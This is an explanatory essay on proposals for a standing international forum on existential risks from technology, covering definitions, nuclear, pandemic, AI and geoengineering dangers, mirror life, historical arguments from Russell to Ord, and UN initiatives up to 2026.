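# A standing international forum on existential risks from technology

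## What a standing forum on existential risk is

A standing forum on existential risk would be a recurring international meeting about dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. It would have a lasting mandate and a permanent staff. Governments would attend, along with scientists, companies and civil-society groups if the founders allowed it. Participants would share knowledge and debate what to do, but would leave binding rules to other bodies. Researchers, former heads of government and campaign groups have proposed such meetings since at least 2017. They are most concerned about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI).

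### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either humanity's premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Sebastian Farquhar and five co-authors wrote the report with funding from Finland's foreign ministry.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that includes existential risk. It means a risk of very grave worldwide harm, such as the collapse of civilisation, whether or not people could recover from it. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster-reduction office, instead reserve the term for catastrophes from which recovery is possible. They set the threshold at the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or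 a change in humanity's future course, but admit that the 10 per cent is arbitrary and note that other researchers have proposed 25. By their estimate, COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, around 0.1 per cent of the population, so a catastrophe would have to kill roughly a hundred times as many to reach the 10 per cent threshold.

Suppose that a nuclear war and the famine after it kill nine people in ten. The survivors farm and fish along a few southern coasts, and their descendants live like that for thousands of years without ever rebuilding an industrial society. This is an existential catastrophe even though humanity survives, because the Global Priorities Project's definition explicitly includes survivors who cannot rebuild. If the descendants instead have cities and universities again after five centuries, the same war is only a global catastrophe. Nobody could tell the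 two cases apart at the time of the war, because they differ only in whether the descendants recover.

No one can forecast with much confidence whether society would recover from such a catastrophe. The Global Priorities Project found no event in the last few thousand years that killed more than a fifth of humanity, so there is no precedent to reason from, and it stayed neutral on whether society would recover. A forum whose charter covered only strictly defined existential risks would have to settle that question before it could put nuclear war on its agenda.

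The distinction matters to its defenders because of an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the total war prevents all the generations that might have followed. Farquhar and his co-authors largely accept this, but they note that Parfit seems to assume the surviving 1 per cent would recover, and they grant that people can reasonably reject the argument's ethics.

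Officials use the words more loosely. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters in September 2026 that the world faces three "existential threats", runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to *Guterres Names AI Control-Loss Among Current Existential Threats Facing Humanity* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Even severe inequality does not meet the 2017 definition without an explanation of how it would destroy humanity's prospects. A drafter also cannot borrow a UN definition of the broader term "global risk", because the United Nations (2024) stated, in a note introducing a survey on the subject, that it endorses no single one.

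### Where the technological risks come from

Asteroids and supervolcanoes could cause an existential catastrophe, but the geological record suggests that natural events are very unlikely to do so in the next hundred years. The Global Priorities Project judged that human inventions may pose the greater threat. Its account of how they might cause a catastrophe dates from 2017 and may be out of date.

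An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia would threaten human survival mainly through smoke, since the blast, fire and radiation would probably not kill everyone. Burning cities could fill the upper atmosphere with soot that blocks sunlight. In one model, an exchange of 4,000 weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and makes it impossible to grow food for four to five years. Both the amount of cooling and how well survivors would cope are very uncertain.

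The worry about engineered pathogens is that laboratories could remove a limit that evolution imposes. A very lethal natural disease tends to kill its hosts before they pass it on, which is one reason to doubt that a natural pandemic could cause extinction. An engineered pathogen might combine extreme lethality with extreme infectiousness and a long delay before symptoms. In 2017 the authors thought such a pathogen was close to impossible to make, but they expected this to become easier as costs dropped and expertise spread.

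Advanced AI could become an existential risk if people built systems more capable than themselves before learning how to make those systems behave well. It could also worsen other dangers by upsetting the balance between states or helping someone build a weapon. The 2017 report describes machines that beat people in narrow tasks such as chess. That description is long out of date, and the dispute is now about how near a loss of control might be. Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), said in October 2026 that this is difficult to assess (*New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, Associated Press report, Boston 25 News).

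Unlike the other technologies, geoengineering is meant to reduce a risk. The method that worries people most is solar radiation management, which cools the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a thick veil of particles held back a great deal of warming and the spraying then stopped for more than a few months, that warming would arrive suddenly. A war or a pandemic might stop the spraying, so this route to existential catastrophe requires another disaster besides the sudden warming. Sharing the technology widely could make the system hard to interrupt, and most of the evidence available in 2017 suggested that a well-run programme would do more good than harm.

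### How a forum differs from other bodies

Several kinds of institution deal with dangerous technology, and proposals often blur them.

| Body | What it produces | Whom it binds | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment panel | Reports on published research | Nobody | Usually years, with repeated reports |
| Negotiating body | The text of an agreement | States that consent to the text | Until states agree, or at intervals under a treaty |
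| Regulator | Licences, inspections, penalties | Everyone under its law | Indefinitely |
| One-off summit | A declaration | Normally nobody | A few days |
| Standing forum | Shared knowledge, proposals, a record of follow-up | Nobody | As long as its mandate runs |

The case of mirror bacteria makes the differences easier to see. Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, but if someone made one, immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, and it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists working in nine countries published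 this warning in *Science* and urged that nobody create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe. They thought the capability was at least a decade away. The bacterium would, however, start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

An assessment panel would check whether the scientists are right. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety did this nationally in 2025, and that its independent review supported the main findings. An international panel would do the same for all governments and revisit the question as new experimental results came in. It might tell ministers how well a mirror bacterium would survive in soil, but it would not tell them which laboratories to stop funding.

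Delegates to a negotiating body would bargain over a ban under instructions from their governments, and much of the argument would be about where the ban should begin. Individual mirror-image molecules have promise as medicines, and WHO does not focus its concern on them. Some scientists would draw the line at a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. An obvious venue is the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws germ warfare, but its members hold a review conference only about every five years. The last one ended in December 2022, two years before the warning, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will mirror organisms be formally addressed as a biosecurity concern*.

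A regulator would act on particular people. It could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or forbid a laboratory to continue its work. The Straits Times article calls for order screening and for limits on work aimed at mirror life. Existing measures are softer so far. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.

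A one-off summit would issue a statement. For example, participants in a 2025 conference called The Spirit of Asilomar signed an entreaty against creating mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it posed no severe risk. Separately, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed. A general weakness of declarations is that once the signatories go home, nobody is responsible for checking whether anyone complied.

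A standing forum would continue the discussion between the warning and the time when a laboratory could act on it. In its first year it might bring together the scientists who gave the warning in *Science*, their critics, research funders, DNA companies and health ministries, including those of poorer countries, which the *Science* article warns could suffer disproportionately. Its staff would record what the participants disagreed about, such as the mirror ribosome, and commission work on it. In the second year the funders would have to tell the other participants what they had changed. If agreement grew, the forum could give a draft to treaty negotiators or national regulators. If a government or company refused to cooperate, the forum could do little beyond saying so publicly.

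A standing forum can be patient, which suits a danger that is ten years off. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a science-diplomacy meeting that discussed mirror life, raises the question of how early governments should step in when a danger is grave in theory but still years from being real. A forum can give a provisional answer and revise it later, whereas a summit has to answer before it ends.

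### Terms that a founding document uses

A multilateral body is open only to governments, while a multi-stakeholder body also admits companies, scientists and civil society. The term "multi-stakeholder" does not specify whether the non-governmental participants vote, speak or only listen. It also does not specify who may speak for "industry" or "civil society", or who chooses them, and there is no generally accepted procedure for deciding either.

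In official dialogue, participants represent their governments, and other governments may treat what they say as policy. In unofficial dialogue, often called Track 2 diplomacy, experts attend in a private capacity and can suggest ideas that their governments have not approved and can disown. Organisations outside government can do similar work. For example, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement that mirror life should never be created, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter. The statement does not commit either government to anything, but it shows each of them a position that people in the other country can accept.

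A mandate is the decision that creates a body and sets its tasks, limits and duration. It may be a resolution of the UN General Assembly, a treaty article or a communiqué from a group of governments. The secretariat is the permanent staff, who prepare the agenda, circulate papers, keep the records and follow up on promises between meetings. Without a secretariat, the country hosting the next session has to do that work, and a new host may have other priorities.

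### What exists in late 2026

Governments have built forums for single technologies, with the most activity in AI. The United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026 and was open to governments, technology companies, academics and civil society (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). In October UNIDIR announced a separate forum on the military uses of AI, within a new centre with funding from all five major nuclear powers. Boston 25 News notes that UNIDIR's Robin Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Biology has treaty conferences and WHO advisory groups.

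A news search in October 2026 found no intergovernmental forum that covers existential risk as a whole, though it could have missed a small or little-reported one. The closest result was the UN's Global Risk Report, whose 2026 edition covers 28 risks, from financial crisis to geoengineering disasters. The UN compiled it by surveying the opinions of 1,300 people across 155 countries, but the report has no associated meeting, and most of the 28 risks are not existential under the 2017 definition.

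The answers still bear on the case for a forum. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that respondents rated multilateral institutions least prepared for technological risks, with AI and frontier technologies 24th of 28 for preparedness and geoengineering disasters 27th. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* reports that they also thought international institutions were better at detecting risks and issuing warnings than at reducing them. If they are right, another body that only issued warnings would add little. But these are perceptions, which change with the news. Respondents' rating of the importance of pandemics and other biological risks fell more than their rating of any other risk since the 2024 edition, six years after COVID-19 and in the same months that WHO and others were taking up mirror life.

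Some advocates want a body with a broad remit at a higher political level. In *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, The Independent Panel, a group concerned with pandemic preparedness, says it still sees a need for a "threats council" or an emergency platform led by heads of state and government. Such a council would go beyond the role of a forum by directing preparation and mobilising governments in a crisis.

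The lack of a general forum matters most for dangers that nobody has identified yet. The Global Priorities Project's 2017 overview has no entry for mirror life, but under "unknown unknowns" it recommends bodies that watch for new technologies. WHO, UNESCO's bioethics committee and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers each took up the mirror-life warning separately, and a forum confined to AI would have had no reason to discuss it.

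## Testing the case that technological power outruns institutional wisdom

Proposals for a forum usually start from the claim that people's power to destroy grows faster than institutional wisdom, meaning the ability of institutions to foresee what a technology will do, judge it well and act in time. The claim is about a century old, and its best-known proponents drew far more drastic conclusions from it than the need for a recurring meeting. Even if the claim is true, it may not support a forum in particular.

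### From Russell to Ord

In the early 1920s J. B. S. Haldane described an attractive future in which scientific discoveries would make people happy. The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924) that long experience of statesmen made him fear science would instead promote the power of dominant groups. In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931) he argued that a scientific civilisation would be good only if wisdom grew along with knowledge. By wisdom he meant a right conception of the ends of life.

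Bertrand Russell's best-known version of this case comes from a lecture of November 1949, the last chapter of *The Impact of Science on Society*. He saw "a race between human skill as to means and human folly as to ends". He argued that ignorance and incompetence had protected humanity so far but would not do so for much longer. Elsewhere in the book he gave people about fifty years to submit to an international authority or perish. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) lists the four conditions he thought a stable scientific society needed: a world government with a monopoly of military force, enough economic equality to remove envy, a low birth rate everywhere, and room for individual initiative. He put world government first because he expected the other conditions to depend on it, at least in part.

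The fifty years ran out around 2000, with no world government and no extermination. Either Russell overestimated the danger or humanity was lucky.

The astronomer Carl Sagan considered the same race on a larger scale. Some scientists had suggested that we see no trace of other civilisations because every technical civilisation destroys itself early on. Sagan called such despair premature in a 1978 passage that Nielsen (2023) quotes. But he did not think anyone should wait for proof. Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’ Our Global Governance System*, cites his remark that nobody can test a theory about the end of the world by experiment more than once.

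Nick Bostrom stated the idea most exactly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is the present one, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves global problems when national security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

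Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold describes a global catastrophe well short of extinction. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) summarises his remedy as first reducing the risks to a minimum, and only then beginning a "Long Reflection" on what future humanity wants. So Ord thinks the choice of ends, which Russell considered urgent, can wait until people are safe.

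None of these authors proposed a forum as the answer. Russell wanted a world government, and Bostrom thinks that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would take far more preventive policing and global governance. A meeting that binds nobody is a very weak instrument beside these. Its advocates need a more modest argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology increases the harm that a few people can do.
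2. Institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes.
3. Safety benefits the whole world and future generations, so each state spends too little on it.
4. Governments and companies would make better decisions if they shared more knowledge.
5. A recurring forum can supply that knowledge.

### How much harm a few people can do

Nuclear weapons are the obvious example of growing destructive power, but they have not given that power to small groups. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Nine states have the weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. Bostrom attributes much of this to luck. He imagines a world in which anybody could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments would have to ban glass or close physics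 departments, and many cities would still be lost. Nuclear explosions turned out to be harder to produce than that, but nobody knew they would be before doing the research.

Biology offers fewer natural obstacles. The Global Priorities Project pointed to experiments that had already altered avian flu so that it might spread between people. The risk depends heavily on how many people have the necessary skill. Suppose that one person in ten million would release a lethal pathogen if they could. If 10,000 specialists know how, the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.1 per cent, but if 100 million people know how, we should expect ten who would. The motive has precedents, since both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

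One objection is that technology also lowers risk, but the natural risks it can remove are small. Russell himself observed that science had not yet made war deadlier, because medicine and hygiene had offset the better weapons. By 2017, astronomers had found about 94 per cent of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which no earlier civilisation could have done. But an asteroid ten kilometres wide, large enough to threaten everyone, strikes only about once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess of between 0 and 0.05 per cent per century for extinction from all natural hazards together. If technology removed all these hazards but added one percentage point of extinction risk per century, humanity would still be in more danger than before.

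The objection is stronger for technologies that protect against man-made dangers, such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Bostrom and others recommend speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell the two apart years before they exist, and they ask why such selective control should be easier than a simple ban. Either way, a forum would need to discuss protective technologies as well as dangers.

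### How small yearly risks add up

A catastrophe that is improbable in any one year can be fairly likely over a lifetime. If the risk is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
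| 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |

Ord's one in six corresponds to about 0.18 per cent a year.

The formula is sound, but nobody knows what values to put into it. The estimates that Cremer and Kemp collect run from one in six to one in two over this century, but the highest, by the astronomer Martin Rees, covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Cremer and Kemp also doubt that Ord's method justifies the scientific credibility that the public gives to numbers. They complain that journalists read his figure as the chance of extinction, when he also counts permanent collapse and permanent dystopia. Day nearly makes the same mistake when he calls it the chance of a "humanity-ending catastrophe".

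Humanity's survival since 1945 is also weak evidence about the level of risk. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent, the chance of surviving the 81 years to 2026 would have been about 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, it would have been about 92 per cent. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower figure, so it should hardly move anyone who had good reasons for the higher one. For the same reason, the passing of Russell's deadline does not refute him.

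The table assumes that the risk never changes. If a risk of 0.2 per cent a year lasted for only twenty years and then fell to a tenth of that, the total risk over the century would be about 5.5 per cent instead of 18 per cent. An institution that shortens the dangerous period early is worth much more than an equally good one that arrives fifty years later.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) responds to uncertainty about probability with the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm may be irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention. The paper also argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, although lawyers dispute the principle's exact legal form. A government can reject that legal argument and still think a meeting is worth its cost, because a cheap, non-binding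 measure needs much less evidence to justify it than a ban does.

### Why states spend too little on safety

Safety from global catastrophe is a public good, so a country benefits from it whether or not it has paid. Suppose a state with 4 per cent of the world's people spends $10 billion on a measure worth $100 billion to the world. If the benefit is spread evenly, the state receives $4 billion and loses $6 billion overall, while the world gains a net $90 billion. Acting alone, the state would come out ahead only if the benefit to the world were more than 25 times the cost. Each state would rather let others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem.

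People can free ride on later generations too. The Global Priorities Project notes that people alive today benefit from doing nothing, while people who do not yet exist, and cannot vote, bear the harm. If only a tenth of a measure's benefit went to people now living, a state that counted only its own present citizens would need the total benefit to be at least 250 times the cost to justify the measure.

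This calculation proves less than it seems, because 4 per cent of an enormous benefit may still exceed the cost. Suppose that spending $10 billion a year would lower the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.09 per cent. A state of 330 million people would save on average 33,000 of its own citizens a year, at about $300,000 each. Rich governments often accept higher costs per life in ordinary safety regulation. Such a state should therefore fund the measure by itself, even if it cared nothing for foreigners or future generations.

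So when a large, rich state does nothing about such a risk, free riding cannot be the whole explanation. Its officials may doubt the estimates, with good reason. They may also be bad at thinking about very large harms. In a 1992 study that the Global Priorities Project describes, three groups said they would pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds, respectively, from drowning in oil ponds. Day adds that people judge risks by what they have experienced, and that governments rush from one crisis to the next and forget the last.

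A forum could help reduce ignorance and inattention, but it has much less to offer a government that already understands the danger and is waiting for someone else to pay to reduce it.

### Measuring wisdom as delay

Critics can fairly say that "wisdom" is too vague to test. Russell largely conceded this in *Knowledge and Wisdom*, where he wrote that most people agree wisdom has not kept up with knowledge but stop agreeing once somebody tries to define it. His own first ingredient of wisdom was a sense of proportion, which is sensible but hard to measure.

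Delay is easier to count. It is the time between experts recognising a danger and an institution responding to it.

| Danger | Experts recognise it | Institutions respond | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1950s | UN climate panel founded, 1988 | About 30 years or more |
| Damage to the ozone layer | 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | About 15 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Asilomar conference agrees guidelines, 1975 | About 2 years |
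| Advanced AI | 2017 or earlier | First session of the UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | At least 9 years |

The responses differ greatly in kind, so the table supports only rough comparisons. The Montreal Protocol restricted the production of harmful chemicals, while the climate panel only reviews research. Day points out that governments at the 2023 climate conference still could not agree to phase out fossil fuels.

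The ozone case shows that governments can sometimes act fast and resist free riding. The Montreal Protocol took effect only a few years after scientists discovered serious ozone loss. Nearly every state ratified it without a central body to enforce it, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by the middle of this century. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes. The Global Priorities Project offers the treaty as a reason for hope but warns that many existential risks may be much harder to resolve.

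Biologists acted even faster. In 1973 some of them learned to combine DNA from different organisms. They asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments until a conference could discuss the risks, and as far as anyone can tell their colleagues complied. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and its guidelines became the basis for regulation in the United States and much of the world. Sundaram cautions against reading too much into this, because about 150 molecular biologists attended with only one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. But she also argues that training, funding, professional standards and laboratory culture all steer technology. Measuring only how fast governments act will therefore overstate how slow institutions are.

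Institutions have acted quickly when a few people could make the decision and the sacrifice was bearable. A contest between states or companies over advanced AI does not meet those conditions.

A given delay also matters more when the technology changes quickly. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and the first session took place about ten months later. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, it grew roughly three to six times between the decision to hold the meeting and the meeting itself.

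Ten months is short compared with the other delays, and most of the waiting came before the resolution. According to Druzin and colleagues, the UN Secretary-General was already urging leaders in January 2024 to manage the "existential threat" of runaway AI. Counting from then, the delay is thirty months, and the same doubling times would give growth of between 20 and 180 times. That range is too wide to rely on, and a system that can complete tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. A founder who wants to measure delay should fix the starting point in advance, because a starting point picked afterwards can support almost any conclusion.

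Speed alone is a poor measure of wisdom. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Cremer and Kemp cite it as an example of governments using fear to take powers they should not have. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers saw more deaths, even after the researchers allowed for the size and severity of the disaster. Anyone who records how quickly an institution acted should also check some years later whether it did the right thing.

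### Where shared knowledge would help

The last two steps of the argument concern knowledge. How much knowledge helps depends on how a catastrophe would come about, and Bostrom distinguishes four ways this could happen. The right-hand column gives a judgement of how much knowledge would help in each case.

| How it happens | Bostrom's illustration | Would sharing more knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
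| Small groups gain the means of mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Little, and it could spread the recipe |
| Powerful states have a reason to strike first | Missile submarines become easy to track | Somewhat, if mutual fear is the main cause |
| Many people each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Only if they also agree who will pay |
| A technology has a danger that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Yes, if somebody finds the danger in time |

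The case for a forum is clearest for hidden dangers, because the people in charge would stop if they knew about them. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954 another American team calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because the team had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Because the test was secret, outside physicists had no chance to check the assumption, though they might not have caught the error.

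The opposite problem arises with weapons that small groups could make. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard has to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining spreads the secret. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread can cause harm. A forum on engineered pathogens would face this difficulty at every session and would sometimes have to share less than its participants wanted.

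Climate policy is the most awkward precedent for the forum's advocates. Governments have had a respected assessment panel since 1988 and hold regular conferences, but they have not agreed to end the use of fossil fuels, the main cause of the problem. This record suggests that shared knowledge achieves little by itself when governments still disagree about who should pay. It does not show that such knowledge is useless, since emissions might be even higher without the panel and conferences, but showing whether it changes conduct at all would require separate evidence.

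Journals and assessment panels already circulate published research. A recurring forum adds something when it brings out what people would otherwise keep to themselves, such as a company's unpublished test results or a government's reasons for mistrusting a rival. It would also have to do this between sessions. If AI capacity keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow three to eight times between annual meetings, and a paper written for one meeting will be badly out of date by the next.

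### Who defines the danger

Cremer and Kemp instead object to the people who make the argument and to the values built into the definition of existential risk. In their account, a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. It combines transhumanism (the belief that becoming more than human has value), total utilitarianism (the aim of creating as much well-being as possible, including by adding more people) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now). Few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Most of the research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the field has relied disproportionately on very rich donors.

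This affects what counts as a catastrophe. On Bostrom's original account, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if nuclear war killed everyone. The Global Priorities Project's definition, which refers to "potential for desirable future development", closely follows Bostrom's wording. A charter that used this definition would also take on the argument about what is desirable.

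Cremer and Kemp's second charge is that the field can make things worse, a danger they call response risk. Fear of extinction could justify almost any emergency measure. They note that nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack, and to build an unprecedented system of secrecy that did not clearly make anyone safer. Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance worries them for the same reason, although Sundaram points out that Bostrom does not claim such a system would be desirable all things considered.

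Cremer and Kemp also accuse the field of technological determinism, the assumption that nobody can stop a technology from arriving. Researchers who believe this tend to recommend building a safer version first and seldom consider a ban. They offer weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty then prohibited hostile uses and seems to have curtailed further research.

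Much of this criticism is right about the research field, but it does not defeat the case for a forum. Cremer and Kemp accept that people with very different values can agree that extinction is bad, and a forum could begin there without deciding what the ideal future looks like. They propose letting many more people judge which risks are worth taking, and a well-designed forum could help with that. Wide attendance would not be enough if a small secretariat chose the agenda and the same donors paid its salaries. A forum that cannot give orders is less dangerous than one that can, but it could still backfire if its approval made a bad policy look respectable.

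Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom technology is harming now. The complaint has some basis in philosophy. Bostrom once calculated that, given a 1 per cent chance of an immensely large future population, even a minute reduction in existential risk would be worth more than saving a billion lives. Officials who took that calculation literally would have no reason to work on anything else. But the case for a forum does not depend on it, since the $10 billion measure in the example justified its cost even when only the living citizens of a single state were counted.

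The evidence from AI law up to 2025 also suggests that lawmakers had not neglected present harms for the sake of distant ones. Druzin and colleagues found that existing rules dealt with matters such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, and that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Council of Europe's AI convention directly addressed extinction. Present and distant harms are more likely to compete for officials' time. A foreign ministry with two officials covering all technology policy may have to choose between a session on engineered pathogens and one on data protection.

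## Comparing the proposals made so far

Most people who want an international body on existential risk have asked for an office inside the United Nations or a panel of experts, and few have asked for a standing forum. Their plans are still useful to anyone designing a forum, because some specify scope, membership and voting in detail, and governments have already reacted to a few of them.

### An office inside the United Nations

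The Global Priorities Project arrived at its 2017 recommendations by elimination. Farquhar and his co-authors gathered 107 ideas from their own discussions and from two meetings of researchers. They removed duplicates, ideas too vague to act on and ideas that only one particular organisation could pursue. Each team member then separately scored the rest on how hard an idea would be to carry out, how much good it would do and how much effort was already going into it. The 15 highest scorers went forward, along with two from categories that would otherwise have been unrepresented. After further study, the team cut the 17 to six and then to three.

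The first surviving recommendation was to develop rules for research on solar radiation management. The second was to plan and rehearse international responses to severe engineered pandemics. The third was to win more attention for existential risk among diplomats and international organisations. A UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction was one of five ways of doing that, rather than a separate recommendation. The other four were official declarations, further reports, training courses and political representatives for future generations.

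The office's staff would support research on existential risks and connect it with the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in risky activities. They would also alert the whole UN system if a new danger appeared suddenly. Under the proposal, the team would begin inside an existing body, such as the UN's disaster-reduction or humanitarian office, and become independent later if it proved itself or the risks grew.

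They acknowledged that a weak office might do harm, because other agencies could decide that existential risk was no longer their problem, and that the office would probably get into disputes over jurisdiction. In their view, it would also need steady funding while promising not to take money from existing institutions, and it might need a member state to champion it. They also conceded that the UN could adopt all five measures and still achieve nothing tangible.

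Another suggestion in the same report comes closer to a forum, though the report does not present it as one. Because renegotiating the treaties on disease and biological weapons would take years, the report proposes that a core group of states and other interested bodies work on engineered pandemics in parallel and report back to the formal meetings. It warns that thorough planning might require states to reveal their biosecurity capabilities, which they may do only among countries that trust each other deeply. If so, a forum open to every country would need a smaller group for its most candid work.

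Four years later, the idea of an office returned with more famous supporters. Some 200 people, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the Nobel laureate Oscar Arias, asked António Guterres for a UN Office of Strategic Threats, according to The Millennium Project's *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* (2021). The office would coordinate research on threats to human survival and how to prevent them. As a first step, the signatories asked only for a feasibility study. The Millennium Project, an American non-profit that studies the future, organised the letter with two associations of futurists.

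The proposal covered only threats to the survival of the species. Its list of ten included nuclear war, severe pandemics, loss of control over AI and a lone individual with a weapon of mass destruction. It excluded water shortages, concentrated wealth and ethnic violence because, though serious, they did not threaten the species' survival and other UN agencies already dealt with them.

The list also had some odd entries, such as a particle accelerator accident and "solar gamma-ray bursts". The Sun does not produce such bursts. The Global Priorities Project attributes them to exploding or merging stars, and estimates that potentially extinction-level ones occur on average about once every 200 million years, or one chance in two million per century. People could do little to prepare for one. An office that divided its time equally among its ten threats would still spend a tenth of it on these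 bursts. A founding document therefore needs a rule for setting priorities as well as a list of threats.

### What became of the Secretary-General's ideas

In *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 United Nations report, Guterres wrote that some global risks were now existential. He wanted better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risk, but thought governments should act without waiting for them. He also wanted preparations to work for any type of crisis, since nobody knows which one will come next. Three of his proposals are relevant to a forum.

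The first was a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, which the UN would present to member states every five years. The first edition came out in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025), and a second followed in 2026. He had promised a report drawing on "the best thinkers and data", but both editions rest on surveys of opinion. For the first edition, the United Nations asked over 1,100 people in 136 countries to rate 28 risks, which staff had picked from more than 100 candidates.

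Respondents ranked inaction on climate change as the most important of 28 risks. Biological risks came 11th, weapons of mass destruction 16th, and AI and frontier technologies 17th. The ranking exaggerates the differences between these three, since only 1.3 points separate 11th place from 17th, while the scores for all 28 risks range from 23.4 to 37.2. The importance score combines likelihood and severity, so the ranking does not show which risks respondents think could end civilisation.

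Guterres had also wanted to link the report to arrangements for governing the risks it identified. *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, describes one follow-up, a task team on risks to the "information ecosystem". That choice followed from the survey, in which false information stood out most as a risk that was both important and poorly prepared for. It also shows how a broad risk report can lead officials to problems well short of existential ones.

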